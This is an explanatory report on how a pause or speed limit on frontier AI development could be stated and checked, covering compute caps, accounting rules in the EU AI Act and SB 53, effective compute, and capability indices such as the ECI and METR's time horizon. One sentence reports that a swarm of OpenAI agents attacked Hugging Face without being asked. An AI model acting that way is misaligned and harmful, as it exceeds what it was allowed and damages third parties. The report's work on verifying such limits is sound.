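# Measuring compliance with a pause or speed limit on AI development

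## What a pause limits, and why compliance is hard to judge

A pause on AI development is a commitment or rule under which companies stop a specified kind of AI work for a time. Pacing is a milder measure under which companies keep developing AI, but slowly enough that a given level of capability arrives later than it otherwise would. Both concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability reached so far, and neither need affect the models people already use. For example, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and ChatGPT would work exactly as it does today (80,000 Hours, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, 2026).

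There is no agreed unit for the speed of AI development, so whoever drafts a limit has to choose something measurable instead, such as chips, training runs, test scores or release dates. A company can then comply with the limit while its models improve as fast as before, or faster.

### Where the demand comes from

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The phrase specifies no test or amount of computing power, so two honest readers could disagree about whether it covered a given training run.

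The idea returned in 2026, when AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors. Quartz (2026) reported that in June Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a mechanism for developers and governments to jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan read three claims into that request: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to slow down is a good answer to those risks. The signatories did not specify what slowing down would involve.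 The Institute for Progress, the US think tank where Fist and Khan work, called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company), coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In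 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

By December there were many proposals for pacing AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* credits the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought with work on how the United States might do this, but concludes that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like.

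### How a frontier model comes about

Researchers first train small models to compare designs, training methods and mixtures of data, and they keep what works. Next is pre-training, a very large run in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection and picks up most of its general knowledge. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Staff test the resulting model for ability and danger. The company usually puts the model to work internally, often on the code and experiments for the next model, and at some point releases it to customers.

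In practice the order is looser. Teams constantly run experiments, test half-trained versions, and can do more reinforcement learning on a model that customers already have. At any moment a large company probably has several models at different stages. This overlap weakens a limit on any one stage, because the company can move people and chips to another.

| Stage | A limit at this stage | Work that can continue |
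|---|---|---|
| Experiments | A ceiling on computing power for research | Small runs, theory, better data |
| Pre-training | No new large run before a set date | Reinforcement learning on existing models; preparation of the next run |
| Reinforcement learning | A halt to such runs | Pre-training; writing new tasks and graders |
| Testing | Evidence of safety before the model goes further | Work on the model after it |
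| Internal deployment | A waiting period before staff may use the model for research | The same research with older models |
| Release | A delay for outside tests | Everything inside the company |

Anthropic has set limits at several of these points. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (Reuters, 30 November 2026), the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, paused the general release of new frontier models, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future models. The statement that Anthropic "slowed down" could refer to any of these measures, which differ a lot in what they limit.

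### Kinds of limit

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the fullest list of options so far. The first is a halt, a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier capabilities, including those of models used only inside the company. One way to enforce it is to require companies to use 100% of their compute (computing power for AI) for inference (running finished models) for outside customers. This would make frontier training impossible, but the group still sees two ways AI progress could continue. Companies might generate training data early and store it for later, and human engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

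A compute cap restricts a resource without forbidding an activity. The second option on the menu is a compute cap that requires a company to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose results it must publish. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities work. When the AI Futures Project modelled the rule, it assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, making the effective allowance 10%.

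A capability cap limits how capable the resulting model may be. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill for an extreme version, a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. A company may use any method and as many chips as it can buy, as long as its models stay below the cap. This kind of limit comes closest to what people worry about, but developers learn how capable a model is by testing it, and by then at least part of the training has happened.

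Release delays divide commentators more than any other measure. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece, uses "pacing" to mean that investment and research continue at full speed while companies hold back each new model until it has passed thorough safety tests, much as drug makers do. ChinaTalk denies that this is pacing, since capabilities grow as fast as before. ChinaTalk is right under the definition used here, but it also points out that Chinese developers learn from US models once these are public, so a further six-month delay would deprive them of roughly six months of new models to learn from. A release delay could therefore slow the followers without slowing the leader.

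The last kind restricts the use of AI for AI research, and proposals differ widely on how long companies should wait before using a new model this way. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted one of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude to get from the take-off of self-improvement to the capability level he has in mind. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. According to The Straits Times, Amodei defends the rule on the grounds that even a short wait stops a new model from starting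 on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

The AI Futures Project regards all such limits as stand-ins for risk, and in the long run it would prefer to cap risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate how much each company adds to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment), and the company would have to stay under a limit of, for example, 1% a month. A company with a strong case for safety could then move quickly. But the estimates would be subjective, and the group concedes that an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with this rule than with a compute rule.

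### Limits that wait for a trigger

A 2023-style halt applies from the day it starts, whatever the models can do, but several newer proposals apply only once a certain condition is met. Under the Institute for Progress's proposal, analysts would specify which automated research activities would pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff into spreading existing AI or into research that would make further automation safer. Amodei's checkpoints have a similar structure. As NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes them, once a model reached a set capability level, its developer could neither develop it further nor deploy it until it had shown that the model was safe in specified respects.

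A limit that takes effect only at a threshold is attractive partly for political reasons. People who doubt that AI will soon automate its own development can accept a threshold that they expect no company to reach, while people who fear it get a rule that is ready in time. But compliance with such a limit is harder to judge. An unconditional halt requires checking from the first day whether the company has stopped, whereas a triggered limit lets it continue at full speed until the threshold, so the argument shifts to whether the company has crossed it, who measured, and how thoroughly they looked. The Institute for Progress also leaves open how long policymakers would have to act if progress stays exponential.

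Some designs fall in between, such as the AI Futures Project's proposal to begin with a simple, temporary halt and then allow training again under compute shares. The government would tighten or loosen those shares as measured capability rises. Because a company's limit would depend on its own test results, it would have a motive to score badly.

### Compliance in form and in substance

A company complies in form when it follows the wording of the limit. It complies in substance when a given level of capability arrives later than it would have without the limit. Most disputes over a pause are about the difference between the two.

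Form is the easier of the two to judge, though not always easy. Anthropic's 14-day rule, as Häggström quotes it, takes effect after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and it covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". An auditor would need to know when training ended (a further round of reinforcement learning might or might not restart the 14 days), by what measure the model advanced the frontier, and what the research was aimed at. The aim of the research may be the hardest to establish. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate them.

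Substance needs a comparison with something that never happened. For a capability level *L*, the delay is

delay(*L*) = date of *L* with the limit − date of *L* without the limit.

Testers can in principle observe when a company's model reaches *L*, but someone has to estimate when that would have happened without the limit. Suppose a company commits to halting training for six months and does so, and one of its models reaches *L* fourteen months after the halt began. If the company would otherwise have reached *L* in twelve months, the halt delayed *L* by two months, even though the company fully complied. If forecasters can only place the no-limit date between ten and fourteen months, the delay could be anywhere from zero to four months.

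Uncertainty of that size is realistic. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its recent Mythos models on a new and steeper trend, while Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, saw no speed-up in its independent data as of August 2026. According to The Straits Times, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A company that improves its models at last year's rate is moving at half the natural pace if that pace has doubled, but has not slowed down at all if it is unchanged. A comparison with past progress therefore cannot show on its own whether a company has slowed down, and the Institute for Progress acknowledges that "paced" development might still be much faster than today's. Even within one group, the AI Futures Project did not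 settle on a single baseline and compared its proposed limits with two no-limit forecasts, each based on a different colleague's median assumptions.

A statement such as "the pause gained four months" is also incomplete without the capability level *L* at which the delay is measured. The AI Futures Project estimates that a constant cap on research compute gains most of its time at relatively low capability levels. The group most wants delay later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems could be more useful for safety work. A rule on the age of models used for research allows faster progress early on and slower progress later than the limits on compute share do. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that even the observable half of the comparison is reliable. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, he argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers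 "pacing" to "pause".

These difficulties push drafters towards rules about form, which an official can check by confirming that a company has submitted a document. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a mandatory risk report that would be hard to game. He points to Anthropic, which he says wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and follows another in practice. He thinks such reports do good to the extent that companies follow the spirit of the exercise. A company can also break the wording of a rule without undermining its purpose, for example by restarting a forbidden training run a week early and then discarding the result, which gains it no capability.

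A company can follow the wording of a pause and still undercut its purpose without cheating. Suppose a company has stopped all training and only serves customers. Its engineers reduce the computing needed for each answer, so the same chips can do more work when the pause ends. Its product team gives the model better tools and a longer memory, which let the unchanged model finish tasks it used to fail. Its support staff collect the cases where customers complained, which make excellent training material. All of this is ordinary product work, and a rule that only bans training permits it. The AI Futures Project would therefore attach two extra promises to a minimum share for outside customers. Companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data from others, and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from serving customers.

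## Stating the limit in compute

Most drafters start with compute because officials can measure it. They count the arithmetic operations that chips carry out (floating-point operations, or FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens this count to the distance a car has travelled, and operations per second to the car's speed. Counts for frontier AI are so large that engineers write 5 × 10²⁶ operations as 5e26.

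The article gives several reasons why compute suits regulators. Nobody can train a large model without it. Developers can estimate beforehand how much a run will need, and outsiders can check afterwards how much it used. Frontier runs depend on expensive, specialised chips, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. Compute also roughly tracks ability. A model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute increases, though particular skills sometimes appear suddenly.

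In its guidelines for developers under the EU AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts two methods of estimating training compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. For most language models, it can instead calculate 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half of peak speed uses 6.5e23 operations. At the same speed, a run of 5e26 operations would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 117 days.

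A drafter could also count chip-hours, which are easier to check against a data centre's records. But companies could then do more computing in each permitted hour by buying better chips or by calculating at lower numerical precision, which the same chip does faster. The Commission has developers count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Under a limit counted this way, neither change would allow a company more operations.

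### Which operations count

The law article found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. A company that counts this way can report less compute without building a weaker model.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting cost and compute better. The broadest is that developers should count all the cost and compute that went into producing the finished system. This principle is mainly aimed at distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. DeepSeek made it partly by distilling its stronger R1 model, and the $6 million doesn't include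 the compute used to make R1.

Under the same principle, the limit also covers the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is material that one model produces for training another, and the compute used on branches of training that the developer abandoned. If only the surviving branch counted, a company could start ten runs, keep the best and report a tenth of the compute.

Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that are already free to everyone, such as open models, because records of how they were made are patchy. A developer could exploit this by publishing a half-finished base model and then building on it without counting the compute used to make it. They therefore suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released in, for example, the six months before a project began. The exemption would create a further problem for a pause, since a company could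 start from a rival's open model and count only the compute used to improve it.

They would also exempt work done solely to reduce risks to society, such as filtering abuse material out of training data, provided the developer gives a justification that an auditor can check. The exemption makes sense in a law that uses compute to decide who has safety duties, because counting safety work would discourage it. In a cap it is riskier, because anything a company can label as safety work falls outside the limit, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety work with other work.

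Another loophole comes from the trade-off between money and compute. Human-written data is expensive but takes no compute to produce, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot, so a company limited only in spending or only in compute can switch to the other kind of data. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, and crossing either would trigger the rule.

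The remaining principles cover administration. Developers may estimate compute when exact figures are unavailable, for example when they query another company's closed model. They must file a report that gives the purpose, calculation and claimed exemptions for each activity. Regulators should revise thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year.

### How the EU and California count

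Two laws already contain counting rules that a drafter could copy. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations (archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Neither law prohibits training above its threshold.

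| Item | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count, on top of the original run |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Merged or reused model weights | Their training counts | The preceding model's original run counts |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models (graders used in reinforcement learning) | Does not count | Not mentioned |
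| Exploratory research; failed synthetic-data experiments | Do not count | Not mentioned |
| Purely diagnostic tests | Do not count | Not mentioned |
| Permitted error | 30% of the reported estimate | None stated |
| Revision | Commission can change the threshold | State agency recommends changes yearly from January 2027 |

The EU rules are far more detailed. They are strict about synthetic data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Distillation is treated more laxly, because the final annex leaves out the training of the teacher model, although Casper and colleagues credited the Commission's draft with counting teacher models. Even lawyers seem to have trouble with this rule. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that a distilled model's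 compute includes that of the original, which is hard to reconcile with the annex. A drafter who wants the teacher's training to count should say so explicitly.

The research exemption would do the most damage if copied into a pause. The Commission does not count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and gives exploratory research into more efficient training as an example. This is reasonable for a law that sorts models by size, since nobody could say which model an experiment belonged to. But those experiments are much of what a pause is supposed to slow. The exemption is also written on the assumption that people do the learning, so it is unclear whether it covers work where an AI system runs the experiments and applies the results itself.

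SB 53's rule is short enough to quote in a contract. It counts compute cumulatively, so each later round of reinforcement learning adds to the model's total. A company could not reset the count by calling further training an update. But the rule does not mention synthetic data or distillation, which leaves plenty of room to dispute how to count them.

### One run or the whole company

Both laws count compute per model. A pause that did the same would miss most of the compute that a company uses for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. They found the same pattern at two much smaller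 Chinese companies, where final runs made up 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai) of the total.

These numbers are rough. Epoch AI, which produced the OpenAI estimate, took the total from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, so the figure for the last quarter is a projection. It estimated the cost of each final run separately. For GPT-4.5, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. Denain and Wu warn that they measured dollars, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably took a larger share of the operations than of the money. Still, that share would have to be several times larger before a per-run cap covered most of the operations.

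Suppose a company uses 5e27 operations a year on research and development, a tenth of them in one final training run of 5e26. If a regulator limits runs to half that size, the final run shrinks by 2.5e26 operations, or 5% of the total, and the company can move those operations to experiments. A cap on the company's total compute covers both training runs and experiments. It also limits the size of each run, because no run can use more than the total. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that cloud providers can measure how much compute a customer used even when they cannot tell what the customer was doing.

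GPT-5 shows how badly a count of compute per training run can mislead. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each new GPT generation used to take roughly 100 times as much as the last. A cap on training runs set at GPT-4.5's compute would have allowed GPT-5.

A company-wide cap has to specify a period and whether a company can carry over unused compute. Under a calendar-year cap, a company could use all of one year's allowance in December and all of the next year's in January. A rolling twelve-month total prevents this. The cap should also be an absolute number if the aim is to stop growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and a cap set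 as a share of the company's compute would have grown too. The main drawback of a company-wide cap is that someone must separate the compute used for research from the compute used to serve customers, and both run on the same kinds of chips.

### Effective compute

So far the problem has been to count operations properly. But even a perfect count drifts away from capability over time, because developers learn to get more from each operation. Researchers handle this with effective compute. Let *C* be physical compute and *A* be algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, in which *A* = 1. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the compute, then *A* = 3, and effective compute is

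*E* = *A* × *C*.

If a limit freezes training runs at 5e26 operations and efficiency rises 3x a year, a run at the limit will be equivalent to 1.5e27 base-year operations after one year. At 6x a year, it will be equivalent to 3e27. Even after six months, it will be equivalent to about 8.7e26 at the slower rate and 1.2e27 at the faster one.

To hold *E* level, the physical cap must fall as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency multiplies by *g* each year, the cap after *t* years is

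*C*(*t*) = 5e26 / *gᵗ*.

If efficiency rises 3x a year, the cap must drop to about 1.7e26 after one year and 5.6e25 after two, a cut of almost 9% a month. At 6x a year, the cut is about 14% a month. The 30% error that the Commission tolerates also matters here, because at 3x a year efficiency rises by that much in only about three months.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that multiplying *A* by *C*, as the formula does, is only valid if an improvement helps small and large runs by the same factor. There is good evidence that this is often not the case. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced most of the measured gain in efficiency to two changes. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The switch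 to the transformer improved efficiency more in larger runs, with the gain reaching an estimated 352x at typical 2023 budgets.

If future improvements follow this pattern, a falling cap is somewhat stricter than the formula suggests, because it pushes companies towards smaller runs, where the improvements help less. The same study implies that efficiency improves in jumps. A schedule that cuts the cap by the same percentage every month would then be too strict in years without a discovery and much too loose after one.

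### How far the estimates disagree

A falling cap needs a value for *g*, and published estimates vary widely. Older estimates cluster around 3x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several of them. One, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year. Its 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3x to 1.8x a year. Another found a halving time of nine months for image recognition. A third, based on the falling price of running open models, found 3.22x a year excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2x to 6x.

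Newer estimates tend to be higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites 2025 work by Ho and colleagues that puts the gain for modern models at about 6x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a more direct method, looking for models that matched an earlier model's ability with less training compute. It found reductions of 2x to 400x a year, with a median of around 10x, but calls the method quite unreliable. At the top end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated 60x a year by comparing training compute with scores on a general index of ability.

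Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Eli's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* found gains of about 2.5x to 3.5x a year on text prediction and two general-knowledge benchmarks, but more than 10x in mathematics and coding. His overall guess was 6.3x. A regulator who used a coding test would therefore set a much steeper schedule than one who used a general-knowledge test.

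The estimates also measure different things. Matching an ability that another developer has already demonstrated is easier than advancing the frontier, because the follower can copy methods and train on the leader's outputs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for modest abilities fell by up to 8,000x over its sample period, while efficiency gains shared by all developers came to only 7.5x. Training compute grew by close to 5,000x, which explained most of the advance at the frontier. If that is right, a cap on the leading companies' physical compute would slow them more than the 60x figure suggests, and drafters should be wary of using catch-up rates to set a limit on the frontier.

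| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a frozen 5e26 run after one year | Cap that keeps effective compute level |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1e27 | 2.5e26 |
| 3x | 1.5e27 | 1.7e26 |
| 6x | 3e27 | 8.3e25 |
| 10x | 5e27 | 5e25 |
| 60x | 3e28 | 8.3e24 |

The last row would lower the cap from 5e26 to below the EU's reporting threshold within a year. Errors in the assumed rate also compound. If a treaty assumes 3x and the true rate is 6x, effective compute doubles every year even though everybody complies. In the reverse case, effective compute halves every year, and companies will correctly object that the rule is harsher than what they agreed to.

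More data will narrow the range only slowly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold, and suggests that most of the gain probably comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. A single industry-wide value for *g* would also treat companies unequally. *Secret Sauce* found differences of up to 61x in the compute developers needed to reach the same ability, so the same physical cap can allow very different levels of ability at two companies. A regulator could estimate *A* for each company, but would need that company's own experimental results, and the company would have a strong incentive to report slow progress.

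*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as efficiency rises, dangerous training would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and that compute-based governance would probably stop working if a single consumer chip were enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of compute under monitoring has to grow over time, or be large from the start. Lowering the cap without monitoring more chips would miss small runs on unmonitored hardware.

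### A precedent from fishing

Fisheries managers have faced a slower version of this problem for decades. Some limit effort rather than catch, by selling or allocating a fixed number of days on which vessels may fish. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement, a group of Pacific island states, do this for large tuna vessels. Vessel-days, like computing operations, are easy to count, but vessels catch more fish per day as owners fit better sonar, navigation and nets.

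*On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power* (Palomares and Pauly, 2019) analysed more than 50 published estimates of this "technological creep". The average gain was around 2% a year, which doubles a fleet's catching power in about 35 years. To keep real fishing effort constant, a manager would have to cut the permitted days by roughly 2% a year.

At 3x a year, AI efficiency doubles in under eight months. A fisheries agency can get the creep rate wrong for several years and still correct it before the error grows large, but a compute regulator that waits for SB 53's yearly review could be off by a factor of three by the time the review begins.

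### Company triggers and the case for a first filter

AI companies once used effective compute to decide when to test their models. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for them at every sixfold increase. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about 10x a year through better chips, more spending and better algorithms combined. At that rate, evaluations would be due roughly every four, seven and nine months under the three policies, respectively.

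All three companies have since revised these documents. OpenAI's April 2025 version ties testing to planned deployments rather than to a multiple of compute. Anyone who borrows one of the old multiples for a treaty or contract should cite the version it came from and note that each company calculated effective compute itself, from experiments outsiders could not see.

Epoch AI, writing with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, has three objections to compute-based policy in general. The first is that some operations improve a model far more than others, but a simple total of compute counts them all the same. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning raised the score on a hard science benchmark from 48% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 77% for o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks this training took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using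 the same compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

Epoch AI also objects that the usual total leaves out some of the compute companies use. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as was budgeted for its pre-training. Better accounting along the lines of Casper and colleagues would deal with some of this, but it would not show how much each kind of compute contributes to ability.

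The third objection is that a model's abilities in use also depend on its tools and on how long it is allowed to work on a question. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes the underlying model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other software. No rule for counting training compute would capture that gain.

Epoch AI still considers compute useful because developers allocate it before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most capable models will probably continue to come from the largest compute budgets. Compute can therefore identify models that deserve a closer look, even though it does not measure how capable they are. The law article likewise calls a threshold a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

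This is a good defence of thresholds like those in the EU and California, but a much weaker defence of a cap. If a threshold that selects models for testing is wrong by a factor of three, assessors test some models unnecessarily or miss some near the line, and they can adjust the number the following year. The same error in a cap may give companies a full year of progress that the pause was meant to prevent. A company-wide cap on physical compute is still worth having, since it restricts experiments as well as final training runs and an auditor can check it. But whoever relies on it will also need tests of the models to find out whether it is slowing progress.

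## Stating the limit in measured capability

A drafter could write the limit in terms of test results, rather than capping compute and using tests to check whether the cap works. A rule might let a company's best model gain up to seven points a year on some index, however much compute the company uses. Nobody would need to estimate algorithmic efficiency, because a method that made models more capable would raise their scores. But someone would have to choose the tests, run them, and decide how large a rise counts as a breach.

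Five existing measures could serve as the unit. The sample limits below are illustrations.

| Measure | Who computes it | What a limit could require | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Epoch AI | The company's best score rises by at most 7 points in any 12 months | Yes, from public code and scores |
| Time horizon | METR | The horizon takes at least eight months to double | The calculation, yes; testing a new model also requires the tasks and access to the model |
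| OpenAI's version of the ECI | OpenAI | As for the ECI, on OpenAI's scale | No |
| R&D Automation Index | Anthropic | Claude leads at most 25% of the company's AI research | No |
| Twofold speed-up test | Anthropic | Training stops once AI has doubled the rate of progress | Only with access to Anthropic's records |

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. A limit that lasts longer can't rely on a single benchmark. The ECI combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale.

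Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

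Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of scores, which lets it compare models scored on different tests. The calculation doesn't use release dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It publishes a 90% interval for every other model.

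According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before answering). The recent rise is slightly faster, at about 15 points a year, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A limit of 7 points a year would roughly halve that pace.

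The drafter also has to say whose score counts. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the industry's record rose by 9.4 points, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's own best score rose by 12.5 points over almost the same period, because it started about three points behind Google's. The points Anthropic gained in catching up with Google would have counted toward a limit on each company's own best score, but not toward a limit on the industry's record.

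Outsiders can check the ECI more easily than any of the other measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper on which the index is based, comes with published code. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, provides an online copy of the underlying scores so that others can build a different index from them. Google DeepMind funded the original work and DeepMind researchers took part in it, so a rival bound by the limit might object to the unit.

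### How the index can mislead

The individual benchmarks behind the ECI still saturate. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model's score rises from 10% to 90% over about 21 ECI points, which the frontier gains in a year and a half at the current pace. Epoch AI rates a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so it needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks. Adding them can change the ECI scores of models it has already rated.

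Epoch AI says that a model's score may shift slightly even when its own data have not changed, because all the scores are recalculated together. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, published in July 2026, reported scores of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. In Epoch AI's September table, they scored 161.6 and 162.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol was behind both at 161.1. The intervals overlap so much that neither ranking means much. But Opus 5 gained between two and three points after its release, perhaps partly because Epoch AI had more test results for it by then. A limit of 7 points a year would allow a gain of that size in roughly four months.

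Replacing an index's tests can change its scores much more. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published three versions of its Intelligence Index in about a week in September 2026. In the first, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Fable led 57 to 55 in the second, and both models scored 53 in the third. Neither company had changed its model. To avoid this problem, a contract should name the version of the index and require the tester to score the starting and later models on the same tests and in the same calculation.

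The ECI can also miss the kind of progress that a pause is mainly meant to limit. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it excels in its field, so a company could improve its models at AI research while their general score hardly moved. Conversely, if developers optimise for well-known benchmarks, the index overstates what their models can do. Epoch AI already publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a drafter could ask for one on AI research.

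### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit than the ECI. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's public data and describes how METR calculates the time horizon.

METR has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, each with a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. It pays several engineers to attempt each task, typically making about four attempts in all, and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurements and used an expert's figure instead. Each AI model then attempts the tasks repeatedly without help. For each model, METR fits a curve for the probability of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

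log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*).

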